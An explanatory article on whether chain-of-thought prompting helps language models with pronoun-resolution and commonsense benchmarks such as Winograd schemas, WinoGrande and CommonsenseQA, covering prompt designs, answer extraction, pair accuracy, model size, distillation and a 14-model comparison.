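# Chain-of-thought prompting for coreference and commonsense reasoning: when written steps help and when they hurt

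## Pronoun puzzles, step-by-step prompts and ways of scoring

Chain-of-thought prompting, also called step-by-step prompting, gets a language model (a program trained to predict text) to write intermediate steps, called the chain, before it answers a question. The prompt contains either an instruction, such as "Let's think step by step", or worked examples. Direct prompting asks for the answer without these steps. On school arithmetic, the two methods can produce very different results. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, raised one model's accuracy on a set of word problems from 17.7% to 78.7% by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt.

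Arithmetic has steps to write down, but people usually work out whom a pronoun refers to without noticing that there was a problem to solve. They answer many questions that need only everyday knowledge in the same way. It is less obvious what written steps can add to these tasks.

### The Winograd schema

In the sentence "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so weak," "he" is the man. If the last word were "heavy", "he" would be the son. Coreference resolution is the task of identifying which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing, and a pronoun's antecedent is the noun or name it refers to. Readers can find the antecedent here because they know that a lift fails when the lifter is too weak or the load is too heavy. Grammar alone doesn't settle it, since the man and the son are both singular and male. Commonsense reasoning means drawing on knowledge of this kind,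 which nearly everyone has but rarely states.

The two versions make up a Winograd schema, a pair of nearly identical "twin" sentences in which changing a word or two changes the pronoun's antecedent. The schema is named after Terry Winograd. In his 1972 example, town councillors refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence in one version and advocated it in the other.

In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed a test built from such schemas to replace the Turing test, in which a machine passes if an interrogator cannot tell its typed conversation from a person's. They objected that Turing's test rewards deception, because the machine has to pretend to be a person. They also argued that free conversation leaves room for jokes and evasions, and that two judges may disagree about the same transcript. A schema offers two candidate answers,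 one of them right, and needs no expert to grade it.

They also wanted the schemas to be "Google-proof", meaning that a large body of English text would not help much in finding the answer. This ruled out a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since racecars and speed often appear together in text. Replacing the racecar with a delivery truck weakens that clue. The twin sentences also guard against shortcuts, because any strategy that ignores the changed word, such as always picking the noun mentioned first, gives the same answer for both sentences and so must be wrong for one.

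Good schemas were slow to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the original collection, managed about three an hour, according to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022). The standard set has only 273 questions, and a later check found that 37 of them can be solved by word association after all.

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) aimed to build a large dataset in *WINOGRANDE*. They paid crowd workers to write 77,000 questions, in twins, around randomly assigned topics. Other workers checked each question, and 53,000 passed. To catch giveaways that people miss, the team used a language model, RoBERTa, to turn each question into a list of numbers. They then trained 64 very simple classifiers on the lists for random subsets of the questions and had each classifier predict the answers to the rest. If at least three quarters of the classifiers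 that had not trained on a question answered it correctly, the question probably contained a statistical cue and became a candidate for removal. Some cues were subtler than word pairs. In one rejected schema, a climber who could manage only beginner walls was "weak" and the other, on advanced walls, was "strong", so a model could find the answer by matching negative with negative and positive with positive.

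The filter left 12,282 questions. The figure of 44,000 usually given for WinoGrande includes about 31,000 that the filter rejected and the team released as extra training data. After filtering, a RoBERTa model given only the words around the blank scored 50.0% on the test questions, which is chance, so the filter worked against local word association. Human accuracy was 94%, based on a majority vote of three workers on each question. Questions had entered the set only if most of an earlier three workers answered them correctly. The voting and the earlier screening probably make the figure slightly higher than an individual reader would score.

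Another drawback of the filter was that it often removed one twin and kept the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues put the share of filtered questions without a twin at about a third, while Kocijan and colleagues counted 56%. Kocijan and colleagues also found questions that contain their own answer, such as one about which items were square in a sentence that had just mentioned square tablecloths.

Meanwhile language models had come close to human scores on the original set. At a 2016 contest, the best of six systems got 58% on a collection of 60 pronoun problems. In 2018 researchers got 63.7% on the 273 questions by replacing the pronoun with each candidate and choosing the sentence a language model rated more probable. Fine-tuning, or further training, on pronoun problems raised the score to 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November, when Sakaguchi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on WinoGrande.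 GPT-3 reached 88.3% in 2020 without fine-tuning. Most human scores on the same material lie between 92% and 97%.

It is unclear how much commonsense reasoning went into those scores. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) deleted both candidate nouns from the sentences, leaving nonsense like "doesn't fit into because it is too large". A fine-tuned RoBERTa still chose correctly 60.7% of the time. They also point out that GPT-3's training text included some of the questions. Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom had helped design the challenge, concluded that solving Winograd schemas is not a surrogate for commonsense reasoning.

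Four other question sets recur in research on written steps, and they test everyday knowledge rather than pronouns. CommonsenseQA gives five options for questions such as where one would find a well-used toy car. Each PIQA question describes a practical goal and gives two methods, only one of which would achieve it. Social IQa questions describe a social situation and give three options for, say, a person's motive or likely reaction. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions for which the reader must work out the intermediate steps, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", which gave the paper that introduced the set its title.

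### Three ways to put the question

A direct prompt for the lifting schema might read:

> The man couldn't lift his son because he was so weak. Who was weak? (A) the man (B) his son. The answer is

The model continues with a letter, and that is all.

This prompt is also zero-shot, meaning that it contains no solved examples. The zero-shot form of chain-of-thought prompting, which Kojima and colleagues introduced, uses the model twice. The first prompt elicits the chain:

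> The man couldn't lift his son because he was so weak. Who was weak? (A) the man (B) his son. Let's think step by step.

The model might go on: "The man was trying to lift his son. Lifting takes strength. If weakness made the lift fail, it was the man's weakness." The researcher then sends back the question, the trigger sentence and the chain as one text, with a new ending:

> Therefore, between A and B, the answer is

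The model writes its answer after the chain of thought, so it predicts the answer from text that includes the chain.

A few-shot prompt contains one or more solved examples. In few-shot chain-of-thought prompting, each example has its steps written out:

> The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small. What is too small? (A) the trophy (B) the suitcase. Things don't fit when the container is too small, and the suitcase is the container. The answer is B.
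>
> The man couldn't lift his son because he was so weak. Who was weak? (A) the man (B) his son.

One pass is enough here, because the model tends to imitate the whole pattern, including the closing phrase. However, somebody has to write good examples for each task. The model also learns more than reasoning from the examples. When Kojima and colleagues gave a model worked CommonsenseQA examples and then tested it on multiple-choice algebra, accuracy still rose from 22.4% to 31.9%. They attributed much of the gain to the shared answer format. A fair test of written steps therefore compares few-shot chains with few-shot direct answers, using the same examples. Comparing few-shot chains with a zero-shot direct prompt mixes the effect of the steps with the effect of seeing examples.

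Researchers using Winograd schemas must also choose whether to show the model the twins separately or together. Han, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Reversed Winograd Schema Challenge*, put both in one prompt and asked the model to compare them, with a worked example that explained each twin in turn. This choice affects the scoring, as the baselines below show. The choice of prompt matters less with some recent models, because their developers trained them to write a chain before answering even if the prompt doesn't ask for one.

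### Getting the answer out of the text

A scoring program has to turn the model's text into one of the permitted answers. For multiple-choice questions, Kojima and colleagues took the first capital letter after the closing phrase, and for yes-or-no questions, the first "yes" or "no". With few-shot prompts, they looked for the words "The answer is" and read what followed. If the phrase was missing, they searched backwards from the end of the text.

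Such rules can score a reply too generously or too harshly. Asked what is necessary for getting in shape, the model in one of their examples wrote a sensible chain about exercise, diet and sleep, and then answered "B, C, and D". The correct option was B, exercise, so under a literal first-letter rule the reply counts as correct, even though the model did not choose between the options. A reply that opened with "Both" would also count as B. A model may also give the right name in a form that the program does not recognise, or reach its text limit before it answers. *xFinder (2024)*, which treats extraction as a separate problem, includes the outcome "No valid answer" for text in which no sentence states one. Most accuracy figures count such cases as wrong.

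The closing phrase of a prompt can affect the score more than the chain of thought does. Kojima and colleagues tested direct prompting on StrategyQA with two closing phrases. The model scored 12.7% with "The answer (Yes or No) is" and 54.3% with "The answer is". Random guessing would get about half of these questions right, so the 12.7% probably reflects replies from which the program could not extract a yes or no, rather than what the model knew. With chain-of-thought prompting, the scores were 54.8% and 52.3%, so the written steps appear to add 42 points with the first phrase and subtract 2 with the second. A score far below chance on two-option questions is a reason to check how answers were extracted before drawing conclusions about the reasoning.

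### Single accuracy, pair accuracy and group consistency

Let $c_i$ be 1 if the model answers question $i$ correctly and 0 if it does not. Single accuracy is the share of the $N$ individual questions answered correctly:

$$\text{single accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i$$

Pair accuracy is the share of schemas in which both twins are right. With $P$ schemas, and $c_{j1}$ and $c_{j2}$ for the twins of schema $j$,

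$$\text{pair accuracy} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} c_{j1}\,c_{j2}$$

The product is 1 only when both factors are. Elazar and colleagues write the same thing as a minimum: each group of related questions gets the score of its worst member. Han and colleagues carry the idea over to larger groups. Group consistency is the share of groups of questions with the same underlying rationale in which the model answers every question correctly. For $m$ groups, where group $g$ has $N_g$ questions and the model gets $C_g$ of them right,

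$$\text{group consistency} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{g=1}^{m}\left\lfloor \frac{C_g}{N_g} \right\rfloor$$

The brackets round down, so four right out of five earns nothing.

What a given score means depends on what a model could get without understanding anything. Three such strategies are worth working out for twins.

| Strategy | Single accuracy | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess on each twin separately | 50% | 25% |
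| Name the same antecedent for both twins | 50% | 0% |
| See both twins, assume the answers differ, guess which way round | 50% | 50% |

A model that guesses separately on each twin gets both right with probability ½ × ½ = ¼. A model that answers "the man" both times is right about "weak" and wrong about "heavy", and if it sticks to one candidate in every schema, it never gets a pair right. Both models average 50% on single accuracy, but pair accuracy distinguishes them. If the answer extraction worked, pair accuracy well below 25% suggests a model that sticks to one candidate regardless of the changed word. The last row applies when both twins appear in one prompt, as with Han and colleagues. A model that has picked up the convention that the answers differ has only two arrangements to choose from, so the 25% baseline is too low for that design. For a group of five two-option questions,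 separate guessing gets all five right about 3% of the time.

The two accuracies also constrain each other. If single accuracy is $s$, pair accuracy is at most $s$, when both questions in each failed schema are answered wrongly, and at least $2s - 1$, when each wrong answer is in a different schema. The fine-tuned RoBERTa that Elazar and colleagues tested had 89.71% single accuracy and 79.41% pair accuracy, the lowest possible for that single accuracy. The percentages fit 28 errors on 272 questions, with one error in each of 28 schemas out of 136, so the model never got both twins wrong. In each schema that it failed, it must have named the same antecedent twice, so all its errors were failures to respond to the changed word.

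GPT-4 shows a different pattern in Han and colleagues' results. On the original schemas, zero-shot and without a chain, it had 85.92% single and 80.88% pair accuracy, so it missed both twins in roughly 9% of schemas. With one solved example in the prompt, the scores rose to 91.91% and 86.03%. Double misses fell to about 2%, while the share of schemas with only one twin wrong stayed near 10 to 12%. The example may have mostly taught the model how to lay out its two answers.

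### Four things called consistency

Papers on this subject use "consistency" for at least four properties, and a model can have one without the others.

Consistency across twins means that the answer changes when the special word does. Pair accuracy, the usual measure, is stricter because it also requires both answers to be right. A model that reversed every schema, answering that the son was weak and the man was heavy, would be fully consistent but have a pair accuracy of zero.

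Rewording a question, by contrast, should not change the result if it doesn't change the reasoning. Researchers have tested this by substituting synonyms, changing the tense or exchanging the two candidates. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2020) describes a subset of 131 of the 273 original questions that allow such an exchange. For example, if Bob collapses and Carl comes to help, "he was very ill" refers to Bob, but if the names are exchanged, it refers to Carl. A model biased toward one name or position fails this test. Group consistency also measures whether results hold across rewordings. Han and colleagues use it on concept-reversed schemas, in which they replaced the people or things so that word associations suggest the wrong antecedent. Changing the answer format is also a kind of rewording, and *Improving Score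 Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) cites a comparison that found low agreement between models' multiple-choice and open-ended answers.

Another measure is agreement across repeated runs of the same prompt. Language models often pick each next word partly at random, so the same question can produce different chains and different answers. Kojima and colleagues avoided this by always taking the most probable next word, which makes a zero-shot result repeatable but doesn't show how close the model was to giving a different answer. A technique confusingly called self-consistency uses this variation by sampling many chains for one question and taking the most common answer. A model that always answers "the man" is perfectly stable across runs but can't get both sentences in a twin pair right.

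The last meaning is whether the chain in a single response supports its answer. The reply about getting in shape fails this test because its chain recommends exercise, diet and sleep, while its answer includes muscle tone and sweat, which the chain never mentions. A reader can spot that kind of mismatch, but it is much harder to tell whether the steps contributed to the answer, because a chain can agree with its answer throughout without reflecting how the model reached it. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs? (2025)* collects studies in which models picked the right option and then gave justifications of this kind.

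## The first prompting experiments and the effect of model size

Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google introduced few-shot chain-of-thought prompting in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). They compared it with few-shot direct prompting, using the same few solved examples in both prompts and adding steps they wrote by hand to the chain-of-thought prompt. They did no training, so the difference in accuracy measures what the written steps added.

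Five of their twelve test sets counted as commonsense reasoning, and none of the twelve tested pronouns. The five were CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA, Date Understanding, Sports Understanding and SayCan. In Date Understanding, the model works out a date from a short description; in Sports Understanding, it judges whether a sentence about sport is plausible; and in SayCan, it plans a sequence of robot actions to meet a request in ordinary language. The handwritten steps were short. For "Would a pear sink in water?", the steps were that a pear's density is about 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre, which is less than water's, so the pear would float.

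The table shows the accuracy of two of the largest models, first with direct prompting and then with chain-of-thought prompting. Google's PaLM had 540 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The text-davinci-002 version of OpenAI's GPT-3 presumably had 175 billion.

| Test set | Type | PaLM 540B | GPT-3 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | arithmetic | 17.9 → 56.9 (+39.0) | 15.6 → 46.9 (+31.3) |
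| SVAMP | arithmetic | 69.4 → 79.0 (+9.6) | 65.7 → 68.9 (+3.2) |
| ASDiv | arithmetic | 72.1 → 73.9 (+1.8) | 70.3 → 71.3 (+1.0) |
| AQuA | arithmetic | 25.2 → 35.8 (+10.6) | 24.8 → 35.8 (+11.0) |
| MAWPS | arithmetic | 79.2 → 93.3 (+14.1) | 72.7 → 87.1 (+14.4) |
| CommonsenseQA | commonsense | 78.1 → 79.9 (+1.8) | 79.5 → 73.5 (−6.0) |
| StrategyQA | commonsense | 68.6 → 77.8 (+9.2) | 65.9 → 65.4 (−0.5) |
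| Date Understanding | commonsense | 49.0 → 65.3 (+16.3) | 43.8 → 52.1 (+8.3) |
| Sports Understanding | commonsense | 80.5 → 95.4 (+14.9) | 69.6 → 82.4 (+12.8) |
| SayCan | commonsense | 80.8 → 91.7 (+10.9) | 81.7 → 87.5 (+5.8) |

Some of these gains are uncertain. SayCan has only 120 questions, so PaLM's gain of 10.9 points represents 13 questions. For StrategyQA, the main text of the paper gives PaLM's score with chain-of-thought prompting as 75.6%, which would make the gain 7 points rather than 9.

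GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take several steps, is an outlier. Without it, PaLM's gains cover almost the same range on arithmetic (2 to 14 points) and commonsense (2 to 16). The number of steps seems to matter more than the subject. On MAWPS, a collection of easier word problems, chains raised PaLM's score from 42.2% to 94.7% on problems that need several operations but left it at 94.1% on those that need only one.

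The commonsense sets differ in a similar way. Date Understanding involves counting through a calendar, and Kojima and colleagues classified it as logical reasoning because it needs so little prior knowledge. A sports question requires two facts, such as a player's sport and a championship's sport. Many CommonsenseQA questions appear to depend on a single association, and PaLM gained least and GPT-3 lost most on that set. A Winograd schema usually depends on one piece of everyday knowledge, so in this respect it is closer to CommonsenseQA than to the date problems.

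### The 100-billion-parameter threshold

Wei and colleagues tested five model families, ranging from a few hundred million parameters to PaLM's 540 billion. They concluded that chains of thought raise accuracy only once models reach around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote "fluent but illogical" chains and did worse than with direct prompting.

In one chain-of-thought example from Wei and colleagues, Tracy cuts a 4-foot wire into 6-inch pieces, and the model has to work out how many she gets. The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM wrote that she got 4 × 6 = 24 pieces. The 540-billion-parameter version converted the feet to inches first and correctly answered 8. The researchers also read 45 wrong answers to word problems from the 62-billion model and attributed 20 to misunderstanding the text and 18 to a missing step. The larger model corrected a substantial share of both kinds.

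They stated the 100-billion figure when discussing arithmetic. Elsewhere in the paper they put the point lower, writing that chains hurt most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Their commonsense scores, again with direct prompting first and chains second, don't fit either figure neatly:

| Model | Parameters | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 14.7 → 15.2 | 20.6 → 0.9 |
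| LaMDA | 420 million | 20.1 → 19.2 | 46.4 → 24.9 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 12.0 → 19.2 | 45.8 → 35.7 |
| LaMDA | 2 billion | 20.2 → 19.6 | 52.6 → 45.2 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 19.0 → 24.0 | 53.6 → 50.0 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 19.0 → 20.3 | 54.1 → 46.8 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 19.8 → 24.9 | 55.6 → 53.5 |
| UL2 | 20 billion | 34.2 → 51.4 | 59.0 → 53.3 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 65.4 → 68.1 | 58.4 → 63.4 |
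| LaMDA | 68 billion | 37.0 → 44.1 | 59.6 → 62.2 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 53.6 → 57.9 | 62.4 → 65.4 |

StrategyQA has a rough threshold between 20 and 62 billion parameters. Every model up to 20 billion lost accuracy with chains, and every larger one except GPT-3 gained. On CommonsenseQA, the 20-billion-parameter UL2 gained the most, 17 points, while the 175-billion GPT-3 lost 6 and Codex, an OpenAI model whose size the paper doesn't give, lost 4.4. Models of 8 billion parameters or fewer mostly scored near 20%, the expected score from guessing among five options, so a bad chain could not lower their accuracy much. On Sports Understanding, even the 8-billion PaLM improved, from 55.1% to 75.2%.

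Some of the harm measured in the smallest models was a failure to finish answering. One of the lowest StrategyQA scores, 0.9%, is so far below chance for yes-or-no questions that the scoring program must have found almost no usable answers. When Wei and colleagues read the output, they found that small models often repeated themselves or never reached a final answer. At 7 or 8 billion parameters, scores are close to 50%, which makes it harder to tell unfinished answers from wrong ones.

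### An instruction in place of examples

Kojima and colleagues tested their zero-shot instruction mainly on text-davinci-002, the same version of GPT-3 that Wei and colleagues had used with solved examples. The two designs can therefore be compared if the two teams' test questions were much the same. Where the table gives two scores, the first comes from a closing phrase that names the permitted answers and the second from a plain "the answer is".

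| Test set and prompt | Direct | With chain |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, no examples | 68.8 / 72.6 | 64.6 / 64.0 |
| CommonsenseQA, solved examples | 79.5 | 73.5 |
| StrategyQA, no examples | 12.7 / 54.3 | 54.8 / 52.3 |
| StrategyQA, solved examples | 65.9 | 65.4 |

This model never did better with chains, leaving aside the 12.7%, which probably reflects answers that the program couldn't read. On CommonsenseQA, it scored 4 or 9 points lower with chains when the instruction prompted them and 6 points lower when the examples did. Scores were 7 to 13 points higher with solved examples, whether or not the examples included steps.

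Kojima and colleagues wrote that they had expected no gain on commonsense questions, because Wei and colleagues had found none with LaMDA even when they supplied examples. But in the published scores, the largest LaMDA model gained 4.3 points on CommonsenseQA and 3.0 on StrategyQA, so LaMDA is a poor precedent for expecting no gain, and GPT-3's own few-shot results are a better one.

Kojima and colleagues read 100 chains from CommonsenseQA, half from right answers and half from wrong ones. Of the right answers, 22% followed a faulty chain, compared with 6% for a set of arithmetic problems. In these cases, the model had typically failed to choose one option, as in the reply about getting in shape, and the first letter it listed happened to be correct.

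Among the wrong answers, 62% of the chains contained a commonsense mistake and 28% a logical one. For arithmetic the proportions were roughly reversed, at 10% and 68%. Three of the published examples show how a chain can lead away from an easy answer:

- A well-used toy car is likely to be in a child's room, the model wrote, and a child's room is likely to be in a house, so it answered "house". The expected answer was the child's room.
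- Asked where in the neighbourhood one could use a piano, it dismissed a neighbour's house because "that seems like a lot to ask" and chose a music store.
- Asked where to go for a grape, it named a fruit stand first, continued through grocery stores and vineyards to growing one's own, and then answered "food".

With direct prompting, the model got all three right. The researchers chose these examples, so they don't show how often this happens, but they suggest a reason for the loss. In CommonsenseQA, the correct answer is the best of several defensible options, and a model that considers each one in writing can end up rejecting the obvious choice. Many chains were reasonable even when the answer was wrong, so Kojima and colleagues thought the instruction might be improving commonsense reasoning in a way that accuracy didn't measure. The toy car chain supports this view because every step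 in it is true, but 62% of the wrong answers contained a commonsense mistake, which is evidence against it.

### What solved examples supply

Wei and colleagues' CommonsenseQA examples demonstrate how to choose an answer as well as how to format it. In one, Sammy wants to go where the people are. The chain states that the answer must be a place with a lot of people and selects populated areas over the race track, the desert, the apartment and the roadblock. "Let's think step by step" gives no such guidance, which may be why its chains so often ended with several options still open. This can't fully explain the lower scores, because GPT-3 lost accuracy on CommonsenseQA even with Wei and colleagues' examples.

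Examples also give the model a pattern of inference to follow, and the wrong pattern can lower accuracy below what the model achieves without examples. When Kojima and colleagues put worked CommonsenseQA examples in front of arithmetic problems with numerical answers, the model scored 27.0%, compared with 78.7% with the instruction alone and 88.2% with worked arithmetic examples. In one reply after the commonsense examples, to a problem about recycling paper, the model gave a wrong total in a single sentence with no calculation. The commonsense examples had one or two sentences of reasoning each, and the model apparently imitated their brevity along with their format.

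Sports Understanding questions can usually be answered by identifying the player's sport and the event's sport, then comparing them. Solved examples that followed this procedure raised the largest LaMDA's accuracy from 59.5% with direct prompting to 85.8%. When two other members of the team wrote their own steps for the same examples, accuracy was 75.4% with one version and 81.1% with the other. The wording therefore mattered, but all three versions did much better than direct prompting.

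The facts in the examples seem to help less than the steps the model writes itself. Wei and colleagues tested this by moving the steps in each example to after the answer. The prompt still contained the same information, but the model answered before writing its own steps. LaMDA's accuracy dropped to 63.0% on Sports Understanding, not far above direct prompting, and to 20.9% on Date Understanding, slightly below direct prompting. Replacing the steps with a row of dots, to give the model extra text without content, produced 61.6% and 21.3%. So on these two sets, the model had to write meaningful steps before answering to improve much on direct prompting. Wei and colleagues didn't report this comparison for CommonsenseQA or StrategyQA, where recalling the right fact may be a larger part of the problem.

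### Small models trained on larger models' chains

If a small model can't write a useful chain when prompted, developers can train it on chains from a larger model, which is a form of distillation. This has become a standard way to build small reasoning models, including those that DeepSeek distilled from R1.

Comparing a student model trained on chains of thought with one trained on answers alone can mislead, because the first may also have been trained on better answers. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, avoided this problem by using the same teacher for both, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters and a reasoning mode that can be switched on or off. They had the teacher answer the same prompts in both modes, then trained one set of students on the answers alone and another on the chains plus answers. The students were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to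 14 billion parameters. The training data included a general collection of 1.3 million prompts and a mathematical collection of 300,000.

Their measure closest to commonsense reasoning is the average score on three multiple-choice sets: WinoGrande, OpenBookQA's everyday science questions, and a set of miscellaneous knowledge questions. In the table, the score of the students trained on answers comes before the score of those trained on chains.

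| Student size | General training | Mathematical training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.6 → 43.5 | 45.7 → 30.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 65.2 → 65.0 | 62.9 → 54.8 |
| 3 billion | 72.0 → 75.6 | 70.0 → 69.5 |
| 7 billion | 79.1 → 84.2 | 76.5 → 83.2 |
| 14 billion | 82.3 → 90.4 | 81.5 → 90.3 |

With general training, chains hurt the smallest student, made no difference at 1.5 billion parameters and helped from 3 billion upwards. WinoGrande is only a third of the average, so the result doesn't show the size at which chains start to help with pronouns. The students trained on "answers" also weren't always learning to answer directly, because the teacher still wrote out some steps for mathematical problems when its reasoning mode was off.

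Three other language models graded the replies by finding the final answer and comparing it with the correct one, so strict formatting is a less likely cause of the smallest student's loss than it was in 2022, although a reply with no answer still counted as wrong. Bad chains remain a likely cause. Boizard and colleagues found that chains leading to wrong answers were about twice as long as those leading to right ones at 0.5 billion parameters, and 1.5 times as long at 14 billion. The small students often restated the problem or followed dead ends. *Self-Enhanced Reasoning Training* (2025), a study of small models on StrategyQA and CommonsenseQA, measured repetition as well as accuracy.

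The gains above 3 billion parameters also require more computation. On these multiple-choice questions, students trained on chains wrote replies 10 to 15 times as long as those of students trained on answers. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on answers was about as accurate as a 3-billion-parameter student trained on chains, and took a fifth of the computation to train. A developer who mainly cares about multiple-choice accuracy would do better to train a larger model on plain answers, unless memory limits the model's size.

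The teachers don't have to be huge either. *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) used teachers of 3 and 7 billion parameters to write StrategyQA chains for students of 0.5 and 1 billion, and reported consistent gains. It attributes the students' low scores before this training largely to their often producing reasoning without ending in an answer in the required form. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to give the answer in that form, as with the small models of 2022.

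Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Scaffolding*, doubt that imitation teaches reasoning. They argue that student models trained on a teacher model's text learn its surface patterns, then write inconsistent arguments when a problem is unfamiliar. They instead label each step of the teacher's chain with one of seven functions, such as contrast or conclusion, and train the student to predict the next function as well as write the step. They report higher accuracy and better logical consistency than with ordinary distillation on tests that include StrategyQA and CommonsenseQA. Wei and colleagues had made a similar criticism of small models in general, but the students criticized here had been trained on thousands of chains.

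### What replaced the threshold

The 100-billion-parameter threshold no longer holds. Student models with 3 billion parameters can benefit from written reasoning steps on general multiple-choice questions, and in a comparison of 14 models on WinoGrande, prompting improved some models with 7 to 9 billion. Size still matters, but training now explains much of what once looked like an effect of size.

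In the 2022 experiments, larger models often differed from smaller ones in training as well as size. Wei and colleagues cautioned that larger models had usually also received more training computation. Kojima and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI had fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model, unlike the smaller ones, on newer data. They tested three versions of the largest model, which presumably had the same number of parameters, using "Let's think step by step" on the arithmetic set where that instruction had its best-known success. The original version scored 19.0%, the first fine-tuned version 47.8% and the later one 78.7%. They didn't repeat the comparison on commonsense questions.

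The distillation results support the same conclusion. When Boizard and colleagues replaced the general training prompts with mathematical ones, the size at which chains began to help on the general questions rose from about 3 billion parameters to somewhere between 3 and 7 billion. Students trained on plain answers to the same mathematical prompts lost much less, so the subject matter alone wasn't responsible. Small students seem to have trouble applying a way of reasoning learned on one kind of problem to another kind.

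The model size needed for chains of thought to help also depends on the task. In Boizard and colleagues' experiments, general training with chains added about 15 points on multiple-choice mathematics for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but nothing on general multiple-choice questions. On open-ended general tasks, such as answering questions about a passage, even the half-billion-parameter student model gained 16 points.

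## Comparisons across many models, papers and repeated runs

The 2022 experiments covered a handful of model families and no pronoun questions. For *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected the results of 110 papers and ran their own tests of 14 models on 20 sets of questions, including WinoGrande.

### What 110 papers reported

"To CoT or not to CoT?" started with 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences on machine learning and language processing. A search for repeated mentions of chain of thought narrowed these to 516, and a manual review found 110 that compared chain-of-thought and direct prompting with the same model and the same questions. These 110 papers contained 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets, which the study sorted into 14 categories.

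Chains raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, meaning tasks that a short program could solve, such as sorting words or tracking a coin through several flips. The average gain was 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. Across the other 11 categories, accuracy averaged 56.1% with direct prompting and 56.8% with chains. Many of the largest gains in those 11 categories also came from questions that involve some calculation, such as a navigation task that depends on counting steps.

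The 0.7-point difference may overstate the benefit of chains, since researchers who work on chain-of-thought methods have a reason to choose tasks where the methods do well. Where a paper tried several prompts, Sprague and colleagues took the best score for each method, so a badly worded prompt is unlikely to explain the result. They didn't consider 0.7 points an advantage for chains, because writing a chain takes more computation than answering directly. Commonsense reasoning was one of the 11 categories, but coreference resolution had no category of its own, so the team's own tests are more useful for pronouns.

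### Fourteen models on WinoGrande

The team tested models from 2023 and 2024 without giving them solved examples. Each model always generated the most probable next word, so each score comes from a single run. The team checked that the direct prompts produced direct answers. On WinoGrande, every model's answer began, on average, within the first nine characters of its response.

The last column of the table shows scores recalculated without the replies from which the scoring program could not extract an answer. The recalculation assumes that the team counted those replies as wrong, and that the model would have done as well on those questions as on the rest.

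| Model | Direct → chain | Difference | Readable replies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 71.9 → 79.2 | +7.3 | +7.3 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 60.7 → 67.1 | +6.4 | +3.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 66.2 → 70.7 | +4.5 | +4.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.5 → 60.4 | +3.9 | +3.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 → 89.4 | +3.7 | +3.7 |
| GPT-4o | 86.5 → 89.7 | +3.2 | +3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3 → 66.5 | +3.2 | +3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81.2 → 84.2 | +3.0 | +3.2 |
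| Qwen 2 72B | 80.7 → 81.9 | +1.2 | +0.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67.7 → 68.7 | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| Phi-3 Small | 81.6 → 81.5 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.4 → 49.9 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 74.8 → 72.5 | −2.3 | −0.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.3 → 75.5 | −2.8 | −3.1 |
| Average | | +2.3 | +2.0 |

Ten of the 14 models did better with chain-of-thought prompting, but Sprague and colleagues describe WinoGrande and several other datasets as showing "little to no separation" between the two methods. Whether that description is fair depends on how much of the difference could be due to chance.

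WinoGrande's creators withhold the answers to its test questions, so researchers usually use the public validation set, which has 1,267. If $d$ is the share of questions that a model gets right with one prompt but not the other, and $n$ is the number of questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is roughly

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

If the two prompts' answers differ in this way on a fifth of the questions, which is a plausible guess, the standard error is about 1.3 points, and the margin of error on a single model's gain is about 2.5 points either way. Most of the gains in the table are a little larger than this margin, and the losses are about equal to it or smaller.

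Sprague and colleagues set a stricter standard because they ran 182 significance tests, enough for some differences to look convincing by luck. The tests covered 14 models on 13 question sets outside mathematics and symbolic reasoning. They accepted a difference only if chance would produce one that large less than 0.027% of the time. By the estimate above, a model would need to gain about 4.6 points on WinoGrande to pass. GPT-4o Mini and Qwen 2 7B would both pass, but about half of Qwen's gain disappears without the unreadable replies. The program couldn't read 5.1% of Qwen's direct answers, compared with 0.3% of its chain-of-thought answers.

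"Little to no separation" is a reasonable description of most of the models individually, but it understates the pattern across them. If the 14 models were independent draws from a larger population, the 95% confidence interval for the average gain would run from about 0.5 to 4 points. The true interval is wider because the models answered the same questions and several come from the same developer. The 10-to-4 split between models that gained and models that didn't is weaker evidence, since 14 coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time. Chains probably helped these models a little on WinoGrande, by around 2 points on average, with an effect that varied from one model to another.

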